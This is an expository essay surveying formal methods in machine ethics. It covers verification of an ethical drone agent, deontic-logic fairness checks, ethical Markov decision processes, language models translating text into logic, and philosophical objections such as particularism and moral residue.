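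### An aircraft that chooses the least unethical plan

The best-known verification of this kind concerns an unmanned aircraft. Regulators assume that a human pilot will break the Rules of the Air if that is the only way to save a life, but an unmanned aircraft will do so only if somebody programs it to. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes Ethan, a BDI agent they wrote for such emergencies.

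In normal operation, Ethan uses plans that follow the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the ones it has tried are not working, it asks a separate route planner for more. The planner returns each new plan with a list of the ethical concerns that the plan may violate. Every concern has a rank, and a higher number means a more serious violation. Ethan then compares two plans in roughly this way:

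1. It looks at the most serious concern that each plan violates, and prefers the plan whose worst violation has the lower rank.
2. If the ranks are equal, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank.
3. If those numbers are also equal, it moves down the ranks until it finds a difference. If there is none, the plans are equally ethical.

Suppose that the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land:

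| Landing site | Concerns violated, with their ranks |
| --- | --- |
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), flying below 500 feet (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), flying below 500 feet (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), flying below 500 feet (2) |

The field with people has the worst violation, so Ethan rules it out. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but only the field with power lines has a violation at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road. Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. A slight risk of hitting one person therefore counts for more than near-certain damage to a power line.

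Their formal check used a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. Ethan turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then offers three options. Turning left breaks the rule about turning right. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft. Making an emergency landing carries the same risk, and Ethan would also fly too low and may hit something on the ground. Ethan turns left first and, if that also fails, returns to base.

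Dennis and colleagues let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so that the model checker covered every order in which the agent might try the plans. They verified four properties, one for each concern, all of this form:

`always: if the chosen plan violates c, every untried plan violates c or something at least as serious`

All four held. Each check took between 21 and 25 seconds and explored 54 states.

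Ethan could satisfy all four properties and still make the worse choice by its own rule. This would happen if it chose the emergency landing over the return to base, because both violate the most serious concern but the emergency landing also violates two others. Dennis and colleagues say that similar properties can establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) makes the same claim for a later version, with the qualification "to the best of its beliefs".

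The qualification matters because the agent gets its beliefs about each plan from the planner. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the planner labels the plans and Ethan only ranks them. In the original experiments, the planners were short programs the researchers wrote for each scenario. If a real planner overlooked the people in the field, the aircraft could land on them without violating any verified property.

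The ranking can also be wrong. In a third scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue straight into an aircraft with people on board. The article ranks damage to the unmanned aircraft as the least serious concern and a collision with the other aircraft as the most serious, but the printed code reverses the ranks. By the article's definition, that code would send the aircraft straight ahead. This is probably a slip in the listing, since Dennis and colleagues report that the aircraft turned left. A proof that Ethan always follows the ranking in its code would not reveal such a mistake. The property being proved has to state the intended order separately, as the four properties about the intruder do.

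In later work that Dennis and Fisher describe, the model checker tried every combination of four landing sites, including an empty field, and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a road only if no empty field was available. This check tests the principles as well as the code, because we know without consulting Ethan's ranking that an empty field is the best place to land.

Proving that a robot follows its principles does little to show that the principles are good. In another experiment, Dennis and Fisher had a robot follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tell a robot to protect humans first, then obey orders, then protect itself. The robot had to decide whether to intercept somebody who was walking towards danger. The model checker confirmed that the robot failed to protect itself only if every alternative broke one of the other two laws. Dennis and Fisher used the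 laws as a test despite their "obvious shortcomings" and would not recommend them as a code for robots.

### Proving that a system is unfair

Theorem provers can also check systems that contain no moral reasoning. Some researchers do this with deontic temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the operators for obligation and permission. If G means "always", the formula

`G(O(¬disclose))`

states that at every moment the system ought not to disclose the data. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) applies formulas of this kind to research that uses people's financial data to study their mental health. Its rules come partly from an ethics review and a data protection assessment.

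In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya and Rao (2025) wrote axioms and theorems about fairness and explainability. They applied them to a loan-prediction system and to COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They encoded ethical properties of both systems as formulas and checked these with automated theorem provers. Both systems failed some of the fairness and non-discrimination properties.

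Such a result takes for granted that the formulas describe the system accurately and that they define fairness in the right way. The definition is a real choice. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants and a tool that flags some of them as dangerous:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 10 | 4 |

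In both groups, 80 per cent of the people the tool flags will reoffend, so a flag is equally predictive in each. But among the people who will not reoffend, the tool wrongly flags 10 out of 50 in group A and only 4 out of 80 in group B. The tool is therefore fair by one common definition and unfair by another. A theorem prover can show which definition the tool violates, but people have to decide which one matters.

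Other researchers verify the behaviour of agents. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, build a model of obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions and check it with queries in temporal logic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, present one algorithm that tests whether an agent that learned from rewards has the right obligations, and another that changes the agent's behaviour until it meets them. They demonstrated both algorithms on toy grid worlds and on simplified models of neural networks' decisions.

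### Formal Raising

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, proposed using formal principles while an AI system is still learning. They build on "model raising", a proposal to teach language models values from the start of training instead of adding them afterwards. The formal part is a short program in C. Each principle has a priority number and a test for whether an action violates it, and the modeller can mark a principle as "hard". To compare two actions, the program does the following:

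1. If only one action violates a hard principle, the program prefers the other.
2. Otherwise, it finds the highest priority level at which the actions violate different numbers of principles, and prefers the action with fewer violations there.
3. If there is no such level, it reports that the principles do not settle the matter.

In the program's version of the murderer at the door, an attacker asks where somebody is. Protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness has priority 50, so the program ranks lying above telling the truth. It has no explicit exception for lies that save lives, as in Ganascia's work with BDI agents. The program still records that the lie violates truthfulness.

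Drechsler and Plump work through five examples. They do not prove anything about the C program or train a model with it, and they say that any guarantee would depend on the chosen principles and the description of the world. In one example, an assistant could put misleading emotional pressure on a user. The program rejects this option, but only because somebody has already labelled it as manipulation.

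We can prove by hand that the program's preferences never run in a circle, so there is always at least one best action. This holds because the program in effect gives each action a list of numbers and orders the lists the way a dictionary orders words. GenEth's principle for cars has no such guarantee, because it could rank each of two options above the other.

The same procedure also has unwelcome consequences. Drechsler and Plump make non-discrimination a hard principle and illustrate it with a discriminatory action that avoids a minor inconvenience. Because the program checks hard principles before all others, it would reject a discriminatory action even if it saved a life. It also counts violated principles, not people, so an action that endangers one person and an action that endangers a million can rank equally.

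Principles about time are easy to write incorrectly. Drechsler and Plump want to require assistance within two steps of a threat to life, and they suggest a formula with the operator `next_a[1..2]`. In the hardware specification language they borrow from, that operator requires assistance at both steps, whereas `next_e` requires it at one step or more. A system that helped only at the second step would therefore fail the check, although it helped within two steps.

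### How researchers have evaluated their systems

The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* covers 49 papers from before 2020, which describe 48 machines. According to its summary, over half of the authors gave no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios, and the rest divided about equally between tests and proofs. Its list of systems gives slightly different figures. Of the 50 entries, 11 have no evaluation, 14 have an informal one, 15 have a test, 9 have a proof and one has both a test and a proof.

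The systems of Bonnemains and colleagues and of Lindner's group have no evaluation, while Berreby and colleagues' 2017 framework has example scenarios. The survey counts Ganascia's 2007 programs as proved by a model checker. This gives them too much credit, because his solver finds the answer sets for one story at a time, whereas Dennis and colleagues' tool checks a property in every possible situation.

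Testing a moral reasoner requires correct answers to compare its answers with, and the survey considers three sources. Public opinion differs between cultures, and a majority can be badly wrong, as when many people accepted slavery. Experts in ethics disagree about fundamental questions. The law does not cover most everyday morality; lying, for example, is usually legal. But the survey argues that this problem is less serious in practice, because extreme dilemmas are rare and people mostly agree about ordinary cases. It recommends that experts in each field collect typical cases with answers they agree on, so that researchers can compare systems.

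This seems better than using more trolley cases, which Dennis and Fisher describe as by far the most popular examples in the field. A program that tossed a coin in each case would permit the switch and forbid the push a quarter of the time, and the crude rule "never push anybody" would do so every time.

Agreement is even less informative when the modeller knew the answers beforehand. Changing the modeller's inputs to Bonnemains and colleagues' model can make the double effect framework accept or reject any decision in either story. A match with common opinion therefore mainly shows that the modeller shared it.

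Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program provides somewhat better evidence because it works out from the events whether a death is a means. But they also wrote its rules with the two standard cases in mind, and in Thomson's loop case it forbids an action that many people would permit. New cases like the loop are more informative tests. Machine learning researchers hold back some data for this purpose, and a modeller could similarly fix the rules and then ask someone who does not know the expected verdicts to encode new stories as facts and events.

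Success in such a test would show that the program predicts people's judgements, but not that it is right. Dennis and Fisher note that small changes in how a trolley story is told greatly affect what people think of it, and that populations disagree on many of the answers.

### How much computing does it take?

Comparing plans takes little computation once somebody has labelled them. With 1,000 actions and 100 principles, a program like Drechsler and Plump's needs only 100,000 checks to find every violation. Working out what might happen takes far more computation, as does proving that a claim holds in every case.

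Ten facts that can each be true or false give 1,024 possible states, and thirty give more than a billion. The number of possible plans also grows quickly. An agent with three options at each step has 59,049 plans of ten steps and about 3.5 billion of twenty. Model checkers can often avoid visiting every state by grouping similar ones, but this does not always help. Dennis and colleagues' example had only 54 states, and they left open how well their method would scale.

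For the robot with Asimov's laws, the number of combinations to check rises quickly with the number of options. For each pair of options, a law can favour either one or neither. With three laws, two options give 27 combinations, three give 19,683 and four give more than 387 million, although some of these are inconsistent and could be left out. The published check stopped at three options.

Answer set programs have a similar problem. Before solving a program, a typical solver replaces the variables in each rule with particular people or things. A rule about any three people in a group of 100 can therefore turn into a million rules, and in the event calculus the solver may need a copy of each for every moment. Even without variables, deciding whether a program has an answer set is NP-complete if no rule has "or" in its head. This means a computer can check a guess quickly, but no known method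 always finds the answer quickly. Solvers still handle many large programs well, which was one of Ganascia's reasons for using them.

Conflicts between duties also multiply the number of scenarios. In Horty's framework, two incompatible promises of equal priority give two proper scenarios, and ten separate pairs of such promises give 1,024. A program may have to check many of these to determine which obligations hold in all of them.

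In logics with "for every" and "there is", a prover can eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may search forever if there is none. This is awkward for Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, who permit an action under double effect only if the program *cannot* prove that the agent intends a bad effect. In practice, the program would have to stop searching after some time and assume that there is no proof.

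Approximations can reduce the computation required, but according to the survey, somebody then has to verify that they still give correct results. For language models, Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify arbitrary internal workings with current techniques. They suggest specifying and checking smaller parts, such as the model's use of tools and its most safety-critical decisions.

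Speed matters less if engineers can finish the checks before anyone uses the system. But Dennis and Fisher also imagine systems that learn their users' values over time and recheck themselves against standard scenarios. A check that takes 25 seconds would be acceptable for a smart home that has just learned a new preference, but not for an aircraft with another flying towards it.

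## What do these models leave out of ethical judgement?

Even checking every state a program can reach covers only the facts and rules that somebody wrote down. Several philosophers have argued that these leave out much of moral judgement. Their best-known objection concerns exceptions.

### Can anyone finish the list of exceptions?

In a 1979 article on virtue and reason, John McDowell argued that nobody can codify what a good person knows. However carefully you wrote out your moral outlook as rules, you would come across cases where applying the rules mechanically struck you as wrong, because they had failed to capture what you thought all along.

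Jonathan Dancy argues that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or a reason against, in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him. But if you discover that he stole it from the library, Dancy says that having borrowed it from him is no reason at all to return it to him, not even a weak one that the library's claim outweighs. People's enjoyment is a reason to hold a party, but a crowd's enjoyment of a public hanging makes the hanging worse. Dancy thinks even Ross relied too much on principles, because Ross's duties can be outweighed but always count the same way.

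Ganascia suggested that default rules might reconcile particularists with defenders of general principles. Default rules are a good answer to someone who says only that every moral rule has exceptions, but they don't answer Dancy, who denies that lying has to count against an act even by default. In a card game that involves bluffing, for example, lying well is part of playing well and needs no justification.

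Horty's theory of reasons comes closer. Besides letting further reasons set the priorities among rules, he allows one rule to exclude another. For the stolen book we could write:

`δ1: borrowed from friend → return to friend`
`δ2: stolen from library → return to library`
`δ3: stolen from library → exclude δ1`

A rule now counts as triggered only if its premise holds and the scenario does not exclude it. Horty defines a reason as the premise of a triggered rule. If we leave out δ3 and give δ2 priority, δ2 defeats δ1, but having borrowed the book is still a reason to return it to your friend. With δ3, δ1 is not triggered, so having borrowed the book is no longer a reason to return it. Horty can therefore agree with Dancy that a fact may be a reason in one case and not in another, and explain the difference with general rules. For the hanging, we exclude the usual rule about enjoyment and also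 add a rule that a crowd's enjoyment counts against a hanging.

McDowell's objection still applies, because δ3 has exceptions too. If your friend has confessed and is taking everything back to the library tomorrow, you may as well give him the book. We can add a rule that excludes δ3, but somebody will then find an exception to that rule. The logic allows any number of layers, but any actual program has a finite number of rules, and McDowell claims that every such list will give the wrong answer in some case.

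Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to particularists in 2000 that people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, which would be impossible if right acts had no pattern in common. This is a good argument that a pattern exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can state the pattern in a form a programmer could use.

A more practical reply is that a machine with a narrow job needs fewer exceptions. MedEthEx, a program that advises on patients who refuse treatment, has only 18 possible cases, and an ethicist could check them all in an afternoon. But there are only 18 because someone first reduces each patient to a few scores. A woman who refuses an operation because her daughter would have to pay for it will fit one of these cases, but the scores won't include her reason for refusing.

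### Someone has to see that it is a lie

Suppose the murderer at the door asks where your friend is, and you say you saw him at the market an hour ago. This is true, and you hope it will send the murderer there. By Icard and colleagues' definition you have not been dishonest, because you believe what you said. Many people would call it deception, and some would say you practically lied. Ganascia's 2007 programs cannot be used to examine whether your answer is a lie, because their input already labels it `truth` or `lie`.

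The same difficulty arises with a carer who spoon-feeds an old man because it is quicker than letting him feed himself. A program with a rule against degrading treatment will not apply that rule to her until somebody notices that she is degrading him.

Philosophers of law say a general term has open texture when it has clear cases but no definition settles every case that might come up. H. L. A. Hart's example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car.

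Professional codes of conduct are full of these terms. In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi quote a company's code for its customer service staff. One rule requires all correspondence to be "easy to understand, professional and accurate". Another restricts information about a customer to people who need to know it. An employee could agree with both rules and still not know whether a joke in an email is unprofessional, or whether her manager needs to know that a customer is ill.

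Dyoub and colleagues doubt that experts could write enough intermediate rules to cover every situation, so, as with their chatbot, a program learns such rules from labelled examples. In the case they work through, an employee tells a customer that a product is environmentally friendly, which has nothing to do with what the customer wants. They consider this a breach of the company's rule about honesty. The program receives five answers, three of them labelled unethical, and in under two seconds it learns:

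`unethical(V) ← sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V)`

This is more specific than "be honest", but "sensitive slogan" and "relevant" are open-textured too. A person had to tell the program that "environmentally friendly" is a sensitive slogan and that it was irrelevant here. A rule with only one of the two conditions would also fit the examples equally well, because the three unethical answers are all irrelevant slogans and the two acceptable ones are neither irrelevant nor slogans. To show whether both conditions matter, the trainer would need another example, such as one in which a customer asks whether the product is environmentally friendly.

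Courts manage with open-textured terms because each decision settles a few more cases, and a program could build up precedents in the same way. But a judge also hears the witnesses and decides which details matter. A program needs each new case turned into facts for it, and until recently only a person could do that.

### Language models as translators into logic

Language models can now do some of this translation. Usually, the model turns a text into logical facts and rules, and a solver works out what follows from them. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even the best models tested were often inconsistent in steps as basic as going from "you must" to "you may". In standard deontic logic, that step is axiom D, which a solver always applies correctly.

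According to *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), recent language models can write answer set programs without the carefully designed prompts, hand-written modules or human help that earlier methods needed. To do this, they must work in a loop that lets them correct their own mistakes. But a program that runs without errors may still misrepresent the text it came from.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, measured how often this happens, though with a legal text and not a moral one. They gave several models passages on complaints from an Australian consumer code for telephone companies and asked for default rules with labels for obligation, permission and prohibition. They then compared the output with 52 rules that people had written for the same passages. The most precise set-up produced 36 rules, of which 29 (about 81 per cent)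 matched a human rule in both condition and conclusion, leaving 23 human rules without a match. No set-up matched more than 36 of the 52 human rules.

The models nearly always recognised whether something was required, allowed or forbidden. They made more mistakes with the conditions, including too many or too few, or writing "and" where the code meant "or". Such errors would matter in ethics. Suppose you may break a promise if a life is in danger *or* the other person releases you. If "or" became "and", you could not leave a lunch you had promised a friend to help your choking child unless the friend agreed first.

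These results come from models such as GPT-4o and o3, which have since been replaced, so the figures may well be out of date. People also disagree about the right translation, and better models won't change that. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of Australian copyright law. Only about 3 per cent of their rules corresponded in meaning. When they agreed on a vocabulary first, the figure rose to between 26 and 53 per cent. A model's "error" may therefore just be a different reading. Some models lost marks for including a duty towards customers who want urgent treatment, which is in the code but had been left out by the human coders.

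It is easier to let experts write the rules once and have the model supply only the facts of each case. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) tries this with tax law, and also tries having models translate the statutes. In ethics, a philosopher would write the doctrine of double effect as rules and a model would describe the situation. But much of the moral judgement lies in describing the situation. In the smart home that refused to evacuate people, the verdict depended on whether the bad thing was described as the lights being on or as the electricity they used.

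A test for such translations would also need agreed answers. *DeonticBench* (2026), a collection of problems about reasoning with rules, includes a reference program for each one. For moral stories, somebody would have to decide which facts the reference program should contain, and people often disagree about exactly that.

The closest study to moral reasoning is from October 2026. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a language model extract dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. For each one, the model wrote a premise P and two duties, D1 and D2, as logical constraints. A solver then checked three things:

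1. P and D1 can be true together.
2. P and D2 can be true together.
3. P, D1 and D2 cannot all be true together.

Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. This pass rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a faithful translation fails if the story contains no real dilemma, and an unfaithful one can pass. For example, in *Les Misérables*, the former convict Jean Valjean has become a mayor and factory owner under a false name, and the police have arrested another man in his place. We could write that Valjean ought to reveal his identity, that he ought to keep the factory going for the town's sake, and that he can't run it from prison. These statements pass all three checks. But if he could have handed the factory to a capable manager, the model leaves out that solution, and the solver confirms a dilemma that doesn't exist.

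De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also point out that the solver checks the encoding rather than the novel itself. They say their encoding treats both duties as absolute, so it cannot express that one outweighs the other. They suggest weighted constraints as a remedy, but someone would then have to choose the weights.

### What an overridden duty leaves behind

Even when everyone agrees which duty is weightier, the other may not disappear. Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that conflicts between duties are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If two of your beliefs conflict and you decide that one is false, you stop believing it. If you want to go to two parties on the same night, choosing one doesn't stop you from wanting to go to the other. Williams thought that the overridden duty persists in the same way. Agamemnon, who in Greek legend sacrificed his daughter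 so that his fleet could sail to Troy, might be sure that he chose the lesser evil and still be right to lie awake over it. Philosophers call what is left over moral residue.

Williams concluded that we should reject agglomeration. Van Fraassen's logic rejects it, and so does Horty's on the reading where your promises to Ann and Bob both still bind you. Standard deontic logic cannot represent residue because it has no way to express an overridden duty.

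The case of the choking child is harder for Horty's theory than that of Ann and Bob, because going to the hospital has priority over lunch and no extension contains the lunch. But the rule about the promise is still triggered, though not binding. A program could therefore list the rules that are triggered but not binding, and treat them as what you still have to answer for. You would owe your friend an explanation for missing lunch, but you would owe nothing to the friend who stole the book, because the rule about borrowing is excluded and so never triggered.

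But on an icy motorway the list would also include the rule to go at least 80 km/h, even though nobody owes an apology for slowing down on ice. The modeller could fix this by having the rule about ice exclude the general rule instead of defeating it. Both versions give the same speed and would differ only in whether the agent still owes anybody anything. The modeller has to make that moral judgement separately.

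We could instead represent the debt as a new duty, such as "if you miss the lunch, explain why". Dyadic deontic logic can express this as O(explain | miss lunch), but "if it rains, take an umbrella" has the same form and doesn't describe a debt. Defeasible deontic logic, which Horner and colleagues used for the consumer code, is more precise because it includes compensatory obligations, which make up for breaking a particular duty. The program can therefore record that the explanation makes up for missing the lunch.

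A critic could reply that regret doesn't prove that a duty has survived. Williams himself later described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would expect the driver to feel much worse than a bystander, although he broke no duty. This weakens the argument from Agamemnon's sleepless nights, but it doesn't answer your friend's complaint about the lunch. A modeller can deal with that complaint without settling what regret proves. If a care robot stops to help a patient who has fallen, and so breaks a promise to bring somebody else tea, it should explain the delay and then bring the tea.

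### What if the agent doesn't know what will happen?

Most of these models assume that the agent knows the result of every decision. That assumption does little harm when the aim is to clarify a theory, but it doesn't hold for a real car. A common way to represent uncertain results is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a probability `T(s, a, s′)` that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each such step. A policy specifies what to do in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

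Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2023), in *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques*, added moral values to this model. The modeller marks each value as positive, negative or neutral for the agent, and specifies whether each possible step promotes the value, betrays it or does neither. The program then keeps four separate counts:

| | Positive value, such as courage | Negative value, such as cruelty |
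| --- | --- | --- |
| The step promotes it | Good caused | Harm caused |
| The step betrays it | Good prevented | Harm prevented |

It averages each count over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. It then keeps the policies that do the least harm, selects from those the ones that do the most good, and finally selects whichever is best at the agent's ordinary task. It measures harm by this formula, where ε is a number above zero:

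`harm caused − harm prevented + ε × harm prevented`

The last term gives the model a small version of moral residue. Stojanovski and colleagues compare three policies, and if we ignore the discount for later steps, they score as follows:

| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Good caused | Harm score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 + ε |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

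Including ε makes blue better than green, because harm still counts after the agent repairs it. Without ε, the two would tie, and no harm would count against an agent that repaired it. The definition requires only that ε be above zero, but ε must also be below one, or the agent would gain nothing by repairing harm.

Stojanovski and colleagues tested the model on a simulated car that chooses its route and speed between places in a town, where roads may have many or few pedestrians. They tried three kinds of moral rule: forbidden states, which they call divine command theory; prima facie duties; and the example of a virtuous driver. The table gives what they call the price of morality on three journeys. This is the percentage of value the car loses compared with the best policy that ignores ethics, rounded here to whole numbers.

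| Rule | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden: high speed | 26 | 26 | 34 |
| Forbidden: normal or high speed among many pedestrians | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both prohibitions | 36 | 37 | 44 |
| Duty: normal or high speed with few pedestrians | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duty: low speed with many pedestrians | 15 | 16 | 22 |
| Both duties | 15 | 16 | 22 |
| Virtue: normal speed with few pedestrians, low speed with many | 36 | 37 | 44 |
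| Virtue: avoid motorways and schools | 12 | 52 | 0 |
| Both virtue rules | 64 | 128 | 50 |

The second prohibition and the second duty seem to require the same driving, since both allow only low speed among many pedestrians. Yet the loss is zero for the prohibition and 15 per cent or more for the duty. These figures would make sense if the prohibition in the program covered only normal speed, because the car could then obey it by driving fast past the pedestrians. The article may describe the rule wrongly.

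The two prohibitions together reduce the car's performance exactly as much as the first virtue rule does, because they lead to the same driving. The loss therefore depends on the behaviour the modeller requires, not on the moral theory behind the rule. Stojanovski and colleagues wanted to show that one model can represent several theories and reproduce the trends of an earlier system. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't measure whether anybody in the town is safer.

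Probabilities do make a moral difference in the virtue rules. If the car chooses the action the virtuous driver would take and the action fails by bad luck, the program counts some good as prevented but no harm as caused. If the car deliberately chooses a different action, the program counts harm as well. The models that assume the result of every action is known cannot make this distinction, because in them actions never fail.

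Putting harm first can give bad results when risks are small. Suppose the car could take a sick passenger to hospital with a one-in-a-million chance of entering a forbidden state, or stay parked with no such chance. Unless the modeller also counts staying parked as a harm, the car will stay parked, however much good the journey would do. All the values also have equal weight, so invading somebody's privacy counts as much as endangering their life. Stojanovski and colleagues leave a ranking of values to later work.

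A Markov decision process also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, but a real car may not know how many pedestrians are around the corner. *NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) proposes a system that represents this doubt with three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. In its example, an agent divides water between two communities and a wildlife sanctuary during a drought. If the data from one community are very uncertain, the agent may give that community's needs less weight, so a village could get less water because its sensors are broken. It would be fairer to find out what the village needs, which the system can also do by sending drones to collect more data.

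### Who chooses the moral theory?

The agent may also be unsure which moral theory is right, and no logic can settle that. Ganascia proposes testing whether a system of rules always allows at least one decision. This test could rule out some theories, but "do whatever the general orders" would pass whenever the general had given an order. Philosophers haven't settled the question by other means either, so the problem isn't specific to logic. A designer can show the verdicts of several theories, combine them or leave the decision to a person.

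When verdicts conflict, showing several of them is the most honest of these options, and it suits an adviser like the one Bonnemains and colleagues had in mind. But the designer still chooses which theories to include. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used five, from Kant's ethics to care ethics, and acknowledge that all five come from Western philosophy. A person who sees five verdicts can also pick whichever supports what they already wanted to do. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model to generate arguments for whichever theory they assigned to it, and its tone was equally confident for all of them. They warn that such a model could produce persuasive excuses for a verdict that somebody had already chosen.

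An agent that has to act alone needs to combine the verdicts. We have already seen votes and orders of priority. Some philosophers, including William MacAskill, suggest treating moral theories like uncertain forecasts and choosing the option with the best average, weighted by how likely we think each theory is. Suppose you are 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 40 per cent confident in a theory that forbids killing. Pushing the man off the footbridge saves four more lives than it costs, so utilitarianism gives it a value of 4. If the other theory gives it a value of −w, the average is:

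`0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × w`

You should push him if w is less than 6 and leave him alone if it is more. But a theory that only forbids killing doesn't provide a value for w, so the designer has to invent one. Stojanovski and colleagues' model avoids this by counting every neglected duty and every forbidden state as one unit of harm, but that is also a choice about how much each should weigh against the others.

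Leaving the decision to a person avoids the arithmetic and gives responsibility to somebody who can answer for it. But it takes time, which an operator may not have if a missile is a few seconds away from the civilians. The machine must also avoid distorting the person's judgement or just repeating their assumptions. As a compromise, people could decide in advance which theory or order of priorities the machine should follow in each kind of case. They would then have time to think and to consult those affected, though they could only partly foresee the cases they were deciding about.

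### Is human judgement the right standard?

All these objections compare the models with what a thoughtful person would notice, feel or decide. But people are inconsistent, and their views on trolley cases change with small details of the story, so perhaps a machine shouldn't imitate them.

Lerma and Peñaloza argue that it need not. Their system defines ethical behaviour as reducing harm and unpredictability for everyone involved, including animals, machines and the environment. It is based on free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly an agent's expectations fit what it observes. The agent adds up the expected free energy of everyone affected, adds a term for the environment, and picks the option with the lowest total:

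`G = F1 + F2 + … + FN + F(environment)`

In the drought, the agent could give 70 per cent of the water to the first community, 30 per cent to the second and none to the wildlife. Or it could give 40 per cent to each community and 20 per cent to the wildlife. It chooses the second plan if that plan has the lower total, even if this conflicts with a short-term obligation to the people.

Predictable outcomes can still be bad. A village that expects to run out of water, and does, suffers without being surprised. Lerma and Peñaloza can answer that the agent also has preferences about outcomes, such as how much weight to give the communities' survival. But somebody has to choose those preferences, and that takes human judgement.

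The experiment with the novels suggests that keeping the human standard and removing only its inconsistencies isn't enough. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the dilemmas to train a small language model, rewarding it for arguments that it judged to be better than its other attempts. Training made the model more consistent in one respect. When they gave it ambiguous moral questions with two options, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of cases, down from 14.3 per cent before training. But the model didn't become a better judge. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. When they presented personal disputes from each side in turn, it still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44 per cent of cases, almost as often as before.

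It seems more sensible to treat people's moral judgements as evidence that can be wrong. Suppose someone says that you may move the switch, even in Thomson's loop case, but may not push the man. Berreby and colleagues' program would show her that the loop, like the footbridge, uses a death as a means. She could change her mind about the loop, give up the rule against using people as a means, or look for another difference between the cases, as Kamm did. To choose, she will have to consider more cases and trust some of her judgements about them.
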